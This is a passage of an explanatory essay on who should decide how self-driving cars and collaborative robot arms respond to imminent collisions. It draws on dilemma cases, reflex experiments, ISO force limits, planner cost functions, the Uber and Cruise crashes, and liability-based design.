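# Who should choose how machines respond to collisions, and on what grounds

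## Why someone has to choose how a machine responds to a collision

When a collision is about to happen, a self-driving car or a factory robot arm may brake, swerve, stop its motors, pull back or simply carry on. Its collision response is what it does from the moment a collision becomes imminent until just after the collision is over. Engineers settle that response before the machine goes to work, by writing rules, training the machine on examples or giving it a formula for comparing its options. When a collision puts several people in danger, the response affects which of them gets hurt. Philosophers took up the subject in 2014, a few years after legal scholars, according to Nyholm's (2018) survey of the debate, *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*.

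The philosopher Jason Millar gave an early example in *An ethical dilemma* (2014), written for the robotics news site Robohub. A driverless car is carrying one person along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child runs into the road, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can either hit and kill the child or steer into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the person inside. Millar calls this the tunnel problem, and adds that it is still hard if the harm is serious injury rather than death. The person inside is the occupant, and the child is a third party, meaning anyone outside the car who may be harmed. A dilemma case is a situation like this one, in which every available action will probably harm someone.

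### Reflex and advance choice

A human driver on that road would have too little time to weigh a child's life against their own. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, puts the reaction time in typical accident scenarios at one to two seconds. Most people would act on reflex and understand only afterwards what they had done. Lin describes a driver who, startled by a small animal, veers into oncoming traffic and kills a family, or oversteers into a ditch and dies. Lin argues that neither result is likely to bring a criminal prosecution by itself, because a forced, split-second reaction involves no forethought or bad intent.

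The people who program a car work at a desk, well before anyone falls in a road, and can consult whomever they like. Lin concludes that they owe the public a better decision than a startled driver would make. But unlike the driver, they can't see the scene. They don't know which road, child or speed will be involved, so they have to choose a policy for a whole class of emergencies.

That policy can then repeat across a whole fleet running the same software, whereas a driver's swerve happens once. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, gives an example from ordinary driving. On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on the same Californian highway. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars had kept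 entering construction zones. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Three human drivers would have made three separate mistakes, whereas the three Waymo incidents were probably closer to one mistake repeated. Good responses and effective corrections spread across a fleet in the same way.

### A machine with no drive to save itself

In a crash, people usually act to protect themselves before they start to reason. This self-preservation drive often serves them badly, as with Lin's driver in the ditch, but nobody had to install it. A car or a robot arm has no such drive unless a designer adds a substitute. A car won't favour its occupant over a child, or its bodywork over either of them, unless somebody gives it that preference. A system that learns from recordings of human drivers may pick up some of their self-protective habits, but somebody still chose the recordings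 and decided to keep the result.

So even the priority a car gives to protecting its occupants is a person's choice, and that choice can reverse which object the car should hit, though the physics is the same. In Lin's analysis, a car designed to put its occupants first should hit the lightest thing available, such as a motorcycle or a Mini Cooper before a sports utility vehicle, or an eight-year-old girl before an 80-year-old woman. A car designed to put other people first should steer for the heavier vehicle. Lin suggests that putting others first may be the better policy in both law and ethics, partly because whoever takes an automated vehicle onto a public road has brought the risk there.

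A driverless car can also be empty, which a car with a human driver never is. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported from the state regulator's data that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. If an empty car met the child at the tunnel, almost everyone would want it to hit the wall. It will do so only if someone has ranked the vehicle below the child and the software registers that the seats are empty. If a designer simply copied human self-protection into the machine, the car would protect itself and hit the child.

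Courts can take account of a person's fear, and the law sometimes justifies or excuses harm done to avert a present danger, which lawyers call the necessity defence. Fear can't excuse how a self-driving car responds to a collision, because the car feels none and the people who wrote its software weren't frightened when they wrote it.

### Braking is a choice too

Handing control back to a person, which is often proposed along with just braking as a way to leave ethics out of the car's response, would take too long. Lin cites simulator experiments in which people who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to regain a grasp of the situation, but a typical accident allows only a second or two.

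Braking is the right response in many emergencies, as Nyholm accepts, but it is not always the safest. On a wet road, or with a truck close behind, hard braking can cause a worse crash than steering around an obstacle or driving over a small one. Sometimes braking also comes too late. Lin imagines a car that will hit a girl if it swerves left, hit an old woman if it swerves right, and kill both if it keeps straight on. The case for swerving is stronger still if 10 or 100 pedestrians are in the road ahead and only one person is on either side.

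In the tunnel case, the car has no room to stop. If it can only brake in its lane, it will hit the child, so a company that sells such a car has in effect answered Millar's problem, even if nobody there knows of it. Letting the software pick a direction at random would also answer it. Lin finds random choice troubling because it settles who lives without deliberation, though a defender could say that it at least treats both people alike.

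None of this counts against a car that only brakes. Such a car is simple, and other road users can predict it, but someone still has to give those reasons for choosing it and defend them. Nyholm compares refusing to plan for crashes to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because the ship was "unsinkable".

### The trolley problem

Millar presents the tunnel case as a modified trolley problem, a reference to thought experiments that philosophers have debated for decades. In the classic one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. Either action kills one person and saves five, but people typically accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the person. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the puzzle of why people judge the two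 cases differently.

The pattern carries over easily to cars. In one case, a car carrying five people will hit a heavy obstacle unless it swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian. In another, the car carries one person and five people are standing on the pavement.

Nyholm, who worked on this with Jilles Smids, doubts that the trolley literature is much help here. Trolley cases include only a few morally relevant facts. They leave out who is responsible for the danger, which in traffic is one of the main things people want to know. They also fix the outcome of each action in advance, whereas a programmer does not know what emergencies a car will meet or exactly how each manoeuvre would turn out, and has to work with probabilities. Noah Goodall, who wrote some of the earliest papers on crash ethics, wants the field to focus on managing risk instead of trolleys, but still finds the artificial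 cases useful for stress-testing a proposed rule. Lin also defends them, arguing by comparison that experiments on how weightlessness affects spiders' webs are not flawed just because spiders do not live in space.

That defence works for some purposes, because the tunnel case shows what a rule of always protecting the occupant would mean for the child. But the case helps much less with the choices a real car is likely to face, where swerving might have a one in ten chance of injuring the occupant and braking a one in four chance of injuring the child. Someone who is certain what the car should do in the tunnel may have no idea what it should do given those odds.

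### How much of the driving machines now do

Whether the machine or a human should respond to a collision depends on how much of the driving the machine does. SAE International, a standards body for engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the system may steer and control speed, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives under set conditions, and a human must take over when prompted. At Level 4, no human needs to take over, but the system works only within limits, such as a mapped city. Level 5 has no such limits. Who should choose the response is most pressing at Levels 4 and 5, because nobody in the car has the job of reacting.

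Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, and they are no longer rare. Sataua reported on 18 November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, after pausing its driverless freeway rides across the country. Waymo operated in 14 cities that September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and aimed for 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing the news outlet Semafor. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, was present in 30 cities worldwide by October, and its cars had covered more than 390 million kilometres under automated control, according to Baidu's quarterly results as reported by 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*.

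Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06. But Waymo's own rate still amounts to about 180 injury crashes, regardless of who was at fault, and seven of the company's injury crashes involved pedestrians. Crash rates don't show how many of these crashes gave the software a real choice between one person and another.

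### Three questions and five candidates

Discussions of these cases tend to confuse three questions: what the machine should do, who may decide what it does, and who is liable when someone is hurt. Millar complained in the Robohub essay that the debate had been mostly about how cars should react and very little about who should decide, as though the decision obviously fell to designers because they write the code.

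Two accidents that Nyholm recounts show that who is responsible for a collision is a separate question from how the machine should behave. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars drove into a bus in Mountain View, California. Google accepted partial responsibility and promised to update its software. In May, a man died in a Tesla running on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when it hit a white truck that its sensors had not detected. Tesla accepted no responsibility but also promised an update. The companies differed about blame, but both agreed that their machines should behave differently and took on the job of changing them.

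Being certain how a car should respond does not settle who should decide. Someone may be sure that the car at the tunnel should spare the child and still deny that a carmaker has any right to impose that on the occupant. But the answers to the two questions affect each other. Nyholm mentions an argument that people who choose how their own cars respond are easier to hold responsible for the results. Nyholm also points out that a moral theory can give different advice to different deciders, so it helps to know whether a designer or a regulator is choosing before asking what the theory recommends.

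The choice at issue is over an ethics setting, a rule or weight that determines whom a machine protects in a dilemma case. There are five main candidates for making it:

- Manufacturers could choose, since they build the machine and know best what it can do.
- Users could each choose a personal ethics setting, on the ground that their own lives are at stake.
- The state could impose a mandatory ethics setting, so that every machine of a kind follows one rule.
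- The public could supply the answer, through surveys of moral judgements that designers or lawmakers would then follow.
- Nobody could choose, in the sense that machines would have no ethics setting and therefore no rule for preferring one person's life to another's.

Robot arms raise the same issue, though they work closer to people and move more slowly than cars. When an arm touches a worker, a pre-set reflex stops or withdraws it. In a car, the choice lies mostly in the software that compares possible paths, so anyone who wants to decide how the car responds has to do so through that software.

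## How a collision response is built into robot arms and vehicles

### How an arm detects contact

Robot arms that share a workspace with people often run without fences, so their designers have to plan for contact. Many of these arms have torque sensors in their joints. The controller calculates the torque each joint should need for the planned movement and compares it with the measured torque. It treats a large enough difference as a collision and triggers a robot reflex, a fast, pre-set reaction such as stopping, yielding or pulling back.

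An engineer has to set the threshold at which the arm reacts. A low threshold makes the arm keep stopping for no reason, but a high one lets it press harder on a person before it reacts. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues used thresholds of 10 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, and 3 newton-metres of torque to rule out false alarms. An arm that drills holes or presses parts together is harder to set up, because joint sensors alone can't easily tell the force of the work from the force of a collision.

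### Why a reflex can't soften the first blow

Vorndamme and colleagues divide a collision into four phases. Before contact, the arm can still slow down, change its posture or move out of the way. The second phase is the sharp blow at the start of the impact. In the third, the arm may keep pressing, which can crush a hand against a table. After contact ends, the arm has to resume work without hitting anyone else. Most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from the pressing rather than the first blow.

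Reflexes do very little to reduce the force of the first blow, and a simple model shows why. It treats the arm as a mass *m* moving at speed *v* into a spring of stiffness *k*, which represents the person's body. The mass stops when the spring has absorbed all of the arm's kinetic energy, so ½*mv*² = ½*kx*², where *x* is the spring's compression at that moment. The peak force *kx* is therefore *v*√(*mk*), and it occurs (π/2)√(*m*/*k*) seconds after contact.

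Vorndamme and colleagues imitated a hand with a spring that had a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. If a robot arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms hits this spring at 0.25 metres per second, the force peaks at about 97 newtons after eight milliseconds. To stop the arm within that time, the motors would have to start braking at the instant of contact and slow the arm at about 30 metres per second squared, or three times the acceleration of gravity.

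Designers can, however, reduce the force of a collision in advance. Halving the speed halves the peak force. A lighter arm, a posture that puts less mass behind the contact point, and soft padding also reduce it.

### The reflexes on offer

The simplest reflex is to stop and hold the arm where it was when it detected contact. The arm can also yield. In a zero-g reflex, the motors only cancel the arm's weight, so the arm floats and a person can push it away. In an admittance reflex, the arm moves away from the push at a speed proportional to the force. A retraction reflex drives the arm a few centimetres back in the direction of the push. Engineers can also combine these reflexes. For example, the arm can stop for a tenth of a second and then retract, or it can let someone push the gripper around freely while the motors keep it level.

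Robotics researchers compared nine reflexes on a Panda arm in the tests reported in *IROS 2022 Experiment Description*. They drove the arm into a force-measuring device at four speeds, from 0.04 to 0.25 metres per second, with the device set up to imitate a belly, a calf or a forehead. Ten trials of each combination made 1,080 collisions in all. These are some of the averages at the highest speed on the forehead setting:

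| Reflex | Peak force (N) | Force after half a second (N) | Energy exchanged (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 150 | 49 | 0.32 |
| Zero-g | 144 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| Admittance | 142 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Retraction in a straight line | 143 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Stop, then retract | 139 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The peak force was between 139 and 150 newtons for all nine reflexes, so the choice of reflex made little difference to the initial impact. It had a large effect half a second later, when the arm that had simply stopped was still pressing with 49 newtons and the others were exerting almost no force.

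At 0.15 metres per second, the peaks on the forehead setting varied more, from 74 to 97 newtons, but a small change in the setup between sessions is a more likely explanation than the reflexes themselves. The three lowest peaks all came from combined reflexes, which the researchers designed after measuring the simple ones. Each of those three starts out the same as a simple reflex that produced a much higher peak. For the first tenth of a second, for example, stopping and then retracting is identical to just stopping, yet its peaks averaged 76 newtons, compared with 96 for just stopping.

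### Choosing a reflex for the situation

Some robot arms are still built to stop on contact rather than yield, because a yielding arm can hit something else as it moves away, including another part of the same person. Stopping is safer when the person can step back. If a hand is trapped, yielding is safer because it avoids clamping.

Vorndamme and colleagues propose a procedure for matching the reflex to the situation. A safety expert goes through the task step by step and lists the ways the arm could hit someone. For each hazard, the expert picks a measurable quantity, such as force for clamping or tilt for spilling a load. The team then tests every candidate reflex in worst-case conditions and approves only those that stay within the limits. If the arm enters a situation with no approved reflex, it halts before contact.

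Their worked example is an arm that carries an open container of screws across a table next to an experienced worker. They tested ten reflexes in three experiments. In the first, the arm came down at 0.228 metres per second on a device imitating a hand. In the second, it struck an obstacle with the end of a 19-centimetre lever, which twisted the gripper. In the third, it hit an obstacle above it, and the researchers measured whether it recoiled into a second imitation hand below.

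Stopping and zero-g came out best overall. Stopping made a second collision unlikely but could trap a hand. Zero-g let the worker push free, and its damping kept the arm from swinging far. The admittance reflex made the arm recoil so fast that it exceeded its own limits and went into an error state. A lighter version of zero-g let the container tip too far, while the reflex that keeps the gripper level held the container upright.

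The team lacked biomechanical data for some of the pass marks, so it relied on experience to set limits such as 10 centimetres of travel after contact. The procedure also assumes one robot, one person and a system that can detect whether that person is trapped, which today's sensors can't always do. Factories still mostly rely on a rapid stop, the only reaction the standards set out.

### Force and pressure limits

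The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. The February 2025 edition of its second part, which covers finished installations, incorporates most of a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people (ISO, 2025). It keeps that specification's distinction between quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps a body part, and transient contact, in which the person can recoil. An annex gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The annex is only guidance, but the main text requires whoever builds the installation to measure contact forces and pressures.

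DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the 2016 force limits as 140 newtons for a trapped hand, 220 for a thigh and 65 for a face. The limits double when the person can recoil, except for the face, skull and forehead. An installation must also meet separate pressure limits, because a sharp edge can hurt at a force that would be harmless if it were spread over a pad.

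Setting these limits meant deciding how much pain is acceptable and whose pain threshold to use. For the pressure limits, researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until it began to hurt. The limits are the third quartile, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below them. A committee that went by the most sensitive volunteers would have set lower limits, and robots would have to be slower or better padded. The force limits come from a review of 180 published sources and are meant to keep injuries below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale.

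The standard is also written for workplaces closed to the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult, so its limits may not protect a child. Those limits may change again. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN, records that work on a new document about biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025.

In the reflex tests, all nine reflexes exceeded the 2016 force limit for a forehead, 130 newtons, when the arm moved at 0.25 metres per second, and all nine stayed within it at 0.15 metres per second. Keeping the force on someone's head within the limit therefore depended on the arm's speed, not on the choice of reflex. But the stopped arm kept pressing with 49 newtons, which is also well within the limit, so an installation could meet the limit and still leave a person pinned. This is why DGUV also wants every installation to give a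 trapped person some way to get free.

### Robot maker, integrator and employer

In the first part of the standard, ISO (2025) treats a robot arm as partly completed machinery and addresses its manufacturer. The manufacturer supplies the arm, its sensors and safety functions such as speed and force limits. An integrator then adds the gripper, the program and the workspace layout, and is responsible for the safety of the complete system. An arm that is safe on its own can still stab someone if the integrator fits it with a sharp tool. ISO has therefore dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the standard and describes only applications as collaborative.

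The new edition lets makers of very weak robots, called Class I, use simpler safety controls. These robots must have moving parts of no more than 10 kilograms, a top speed of no more than 250 millimetres per second, and a maximum force of no more than 50 newtons. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) point out in *New standards for industrial robots* that this can leave more work for the integrator, who may have to add more reliable safety functions than the robot came with if the finished application is risky.

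The employer takes over once the installation is running. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, expects employers to check the finished installation before first use and to test it periodically afterwards. It suggests comparing checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the safety settings. DGUV wants yearly inspections and new measurements after the program changes. An employer who integrates a robot without outside help also takes on the integrator's duties.

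This division of labour has had more legal weight in the European Union since 7 September 2026, when the EU listed the new edition as a harmonised standard, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A company that follows the standard can now presume that it meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers. The person the arm may hit has the least direct influence on any of this, though ISO says trade unions could take part in the drafting.

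### From sensor readings to a path

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers nearly 14 metres every second, so most of its collision response has to come before the impact. The software commonly repeats the same series of steps many times a second.

The first step is perception. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that lists nearby objects, each with a position, a speed, a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and a confidence level. Engineers choose how confident the software must be before the car reacts. A low threshold will make the car brake hard for steam and plastic bags, and the driver behind may run into it, but a high threshold may cause the software to misclassify a person as noise. The setting shifts risk between the people in and behind the car and the people in front of it.

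Next, the software predicts where each object is likely to go, usually as several possible routes with a probability for each. The prediction depends on the object's class, because a pedestrian at the kerb is more likely to move into the road than a parked van. If the designers left out a kind of behaviour, such as crossing in the middle of a block, the software may predict a clear road when someone is walking into it.

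The trajectory planner then generates candidate paths, each a combination of steering and speed for the next few seconds. It discards any that the car can't physically follow or that break a fixed rule. If the designers have ruled out driving onto the pavement, for example, the car will never hit a person there to spare someone in the road. The person on the pavement is an uninvolved party, meaning someone who was in no danger until the car changed course. The fixed rule protects that person completely, before the planner compares any risks.

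### Where a weight becomes a choice about people

The planner scores the remaining paths with a cost function, a formula that adds up everything the designers want the car to avoid, and picks the path with the lowest total. A simple version looks like this:

Cost of a path = *a* × delay + *b* × discomfort + the sum, over every person at risk, of *w* × *p* × *h*

Here *p* is the probability that the path injures that person, *h* is how severe the injury would be, and *a*, *b* and *w* are weights the designers set. If *w* is the same for everyone, the car treats all injuries alike.

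In the earlier example, swerving has a one in ten chance of injuring the occupant, and braking has a one in four chance of injuring the child. If the injuries would be equally severe, and delay and discomfort are ignored, then with equal weights the expected harm is 0.10 for swerving and 0.25 for braking, so the car swerves. It will brake only if the weight on the occupant's injury is more than 2.5 times the weight on the child's. Two engineers who set this ratio at 2 and 3 have therefore made opposite choices for the child, though neither may have had a child in mind. There is a separate dispute over which moral rule should set the ratio.

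A cost function can favour the occupant without assigning any weight to people. Suppose engineers measure a crash's severity by the sudden change in the car's own speed, which is easy to calculate. A 2,000-kilogram car that hits a wall at 40 kilometres per hour loses all of its speed. If the same car hits a 25-kilogram child, it loses about half a kilometre per hour. By that measure, hitting the wall is about 80 times worse than hitting the child, so in the tunnel case the car would hit the child.

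The weights on delay and discomfort also affect people's safety. If hard braking is heavily penalized, the car will put it off until the danger is more certain, which increases the risk to anyone in the road.

The last step is a fallback for when the planner finds no acceptable path, a component fails or the car has already hit something. A separate, simpler program may brake as hard as possible. The car may also try to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that poses as little danger as possible. The designers must decide whether the car should stop in its lane or pull over first.

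### Planners that learn from human drivers

Some planners are trained by imitation learning and have no hand-written cost function. Engineers record the paths human drivers take, but not their reasons for taking them, and train a neural network to reproduce those paths. Training typically minimises the sum of squared differences between the network's path and the human's.

If most of the recorded drivers who have an oncoming truck on one side and a cyclist on the other move closer to the cyclist, because only the truck could kill them, a network trained to match them will pass close to cyclists too. The car will then favour its occupant, even though nobody at the company wrote a weight for that and perhaps nobody noticed the pattern.

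Copied habits of this kind are more likely to appear in everyday spacing and speed than in last-second swerves. Recordings contain plenty of ordinary driving but very few crashes, so the network has few examples to copy in a real emergency, and its response is hard to predict. Outsiders can't easily judge how common these habits are in cars on the road, because companies publish little about their training data.

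Pure imitation also has practical limits. Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale, working on Waymo's cars, reported in *ChauffeurNet* (2018) that 30 million examples of human driving weren't enough to train a planner that could handle complex situations. They added artificial examples in which the car had drifted off course, some of which ended in collisions, and penalised the network for hitting things or leaving the road. These penalties need weights, so someone still has to decide how large they are and whether hitting a cyclist counts for more than hitting a kerb.

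Engineers can test a planner for copied habits by running it through pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in who is at risk. One such habit is leaving more room when the car is in danger than when the car endangers someone else.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving software, and a safety operator sat at the wheel. In a 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

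Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and was more than 100 metres away, and braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in under 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle and back. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she was crossing into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

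The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for the next second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard, or the operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded a warning and began to slow gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber allowed the software to brake at full strength only if that would avoid the collision altogether, not if it would merely make it less severe.

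Braking at 7 metres per second squared for one second slows a car by about 16 miles per hour. Without the delay, the impact could have been considerably slower, and she might have survived. But the software had already lost more than four seconds before the delay began, which would have been enough time to stop.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

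The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. Uber itself chose the delay and the limit on braking, disabled Volvo's system, and made no allowance for people crossing mid-block. A few months earlier, it had also cut the crew from two people to one, though its design relied on a human to step in. None of this required anyone to rank Herzberg's life against an occupant's. Uber's engineers were trying to prevent unnecessary braking, but their choices put people in front of the car at risk. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

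### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured. California's Department of Motor Vehicles described these events when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

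In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It explained in its filing with the federal road safety regulator that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's designers had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay where it was after others, so the error made it pull out of traffic when it should have stayed. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to examine the crash, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs but the software hadn't kept track of her. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

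Pulling over after a collision makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Designers of robot arms face a similar choice between holding still and moving away, and Vorndamme and colleagues base it on whether the person is trapped. Cruise's car moved off without establishing that nobody was under it. No safety operator was on board to share the blame, and the first driver, who fled, had no part in what the Cruise car did next. Cruise's staff had chosen when the car should pull over and how it should distinguish between kinds of collision. They also wrote the new rule that the car stays put after a collision like this one.

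## The case for leaving the choice to the manufacturer

The case for letting manufacturers choose starts from their knowledge of their own machines. A regulator or a passenger could hardly have corrected Cruise's cars after the San Francisco crash, since few people outside the company knew how the software distinguished one kind of collision from another.

### What the manufacturer knows and owes

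An emergency rule is useless if the car can't follow it. In Robohub's *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem* (2016), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton pointed out that the software of the time often couldn't tell whether a shape ahead was two pedestrians or three. Developers saw no reason to fix this, because the car should avoid the shape either way. A rule to spare the larger group would force them to build a reliable pedestrian counter for a situation that hardly ever arises. That work would delay safer cars, and more people would die in ordinary crashes in the meantime. Templeton added that developers put nearly all their effort into making the car drive well in its lane. The car had poorer maps and less training for pavements, so sending it onto one would add a danger missing from the thought experiment.

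The manufacturer also controls everything else that feeds into the response. If a regulator fixed the weight given to a pedestrian's injury but not the detection threshold, a company could undo the regulator's choice by accident by making the car slower to recognise pedestrians. Finding out what a rule does requires testing the whole system, and the manufacturer is best placed to do that.

Manufacturers can also be sued over their designs. Since *Larsen v. General Motors*, a federal appeals decision from 1968, American carmakers have had to take reasonable care to minimise the effects of accidents, as the trial lawyer's blog Litigation and Trial explains. People who answer a survey about whom a car should spare have no such duty and are not liable if their choice turns out badly.

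Templeton, speaking as a programmer, doesn't want to choose how a car responds to a collision, and says most developers would avoid the choice by having the car follow the law, which generally means staying in its lane.

### Driving by the duty of care

A team from Ford and Stanford University, including the engineer Chris Gerdes, has developed a full set of rules for driverless cars. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) argues that American law already contains an answer to dilemma cases. Besides the traffic code, the team draws on court decisions, jury instructions and the duty of care (the obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other road users). They say these together form a social contract for driving. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes traced the project to Ford's policy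 of always following the law. The team wanted to know when, if ever, a driverless car may break it.

Under their first principle, the car owes every road user a duty of care and may not breach its duty to one person to help another. It may break a specific traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, it can't avoid the collision legally, obeying would do more harm, and nobody else's safety suffers. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules, including speed limits that human drivers routinely ignore. Where a rule calls for judgement, as with "when safe to do so", the car may take reasonable risks to keep traffic moving.

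The exception for imminent collisions follows the necessity defence. In Florida, for example, a defendant must show that the danger was real and imminent, that breaking the law was the only reasonable way out, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. In a case about reckless driving to a hospital, a Californian judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

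To turn the principles into software, D'Amato and colleagues draw boundaries around the car. The duty of care envelope is the minimum distance the car must keep from others, given its speed, the road surface and who the others are. The collision envelope lies at or just beyond the bodywork, and the software treats a predicted breach of it as an imminent collision. (A third, wider envelope is for passengers' comfort.) When a collision threatens, the trajectory planner works through its options in order:

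1. It looks for a legal path that avoids the collision and keeps everyone outside the duty of care envelope.
2. If there is none, it accepts coming close to the person or object it is about to hit, but to nobody else.
3. If that fails, it may break the traffic code, as long as nobody new enters the envelope and the car can get back to legal driving or a safe stop.
4. As a last resort, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to soften the impact, and still keeps its distance from everyone else.

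In their example, a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line and misses the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane, brakes at full strength and hits the pedestrian. It does this even if hitting the other vehicle would probably have been less serious, because the people in that vehicle are uninvolved parties and the car may not bring them into the collision.

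Obeying the traffic code is much simpler for software than comparing injuries, since it doesn't require estimating anyone's age or chance of survival. It also gives people who follow the rules good reason to expect that a driverless car won't swerve into them. And if driverless cars reliably obey the traffic code, legislators can change how the cars behave by amending it.

### Cases the duty of care handles badly

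D'Amato and colleagues state that a car facing one collision will not deliberately create another. Read literally, this means the car in Millar's tunnel case can't steer into the wall. It brakes in its lane and hits the child, and the occupant survives, though nobody ranked the occupant higher. An empty car would also hit the child, which is much harder to defend. The problem arises because D'Amato and colleagues count every collision as a harm, regardless of severity. A manufacturer could let the car hit objects when that endangers nobody, but the software would then have to estimate injuries after all, at least roughly.

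In a case from Lin, a driverless car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. The crash would give the occupant whiplash at worst. The car can safely turn right out of the way, but the truck will then drive into the children. If the car turns, it keeps its distance from everyone and breaks no rule. The envelopes surround the car, so they don't account for what another vehicle does after the car has gone. A duty to avoid colliding with people doesn't settle whether an automated vehicle should accept a small risk to its passengers to spare others an equal or greater one, which is the general question Goodall (2014) asked in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*.

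The company still has to choose the size of the envelope. Suppose that swerving around a pedestrian would leave 1.2 metres between the car and an oncoming van. A car with a one-metre envelope would swerve and miss the pedestrian, while one with a 1.5-metre envelope would stay in its lane and hit them. The right size depends partly on which actions by other people the designers consider reasonable. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's designers got a similar judgement badly wrong by making no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

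D'Amato and colleagues say that developers can manage all this without new laws. Most of the team is from Ford, which has an interest in that conclusion. Their principles are also partly an interpretation of the law. Under the necessity defence, courts balance the harm avoided against the harm caused. The team chose to replace most of that balancing with a strict ban on involving anyone new, which is defensible.

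### Liability as a price list

Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, expects companies to treat the law as a list of prices. Casey argues that a company trying to maximise profit will try to reduce only the harm it has to pay for. The idea goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 recommended viewing the law as a "bad man" would, someone who doesn't care about ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail.

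In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars. A driverless car can either hit them or swerve so sharply that it overturns with its one passenger. If the company is strictly liable, meaning that it pays for every injury whoever was at fault, one payout is cheaper than five, so the car should swerve. Under the defence of contributory negligence, victims who were partly to blame get nothing. The company would then pay for the passenger but not for the teenagers, so the car should hit the teenagers, even though the two cases are morally identical.

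The same thing can happen inside a cost function. Take the earlier odds, with a one in ten chance that swerving injures the occupant and a one in four chance that braking injures the person in the road, who this time is an adult who stepped out without looking. Suppose either injury would lead to damages of $2 million, and the planner scores each path by what the company can expect to pay:

| Liability rule | Swerve | Brake | Cheaper path |
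|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays for every injury | $200,000 | $500,000 | Swerve |
| Pedestrian 40% to blame, damages cut by 40% | $200,000 | $300,000 | Swerve |
| Pedestrian 80% to blame, damages cut by 80% | $200,000 | $100,000 | Brake |
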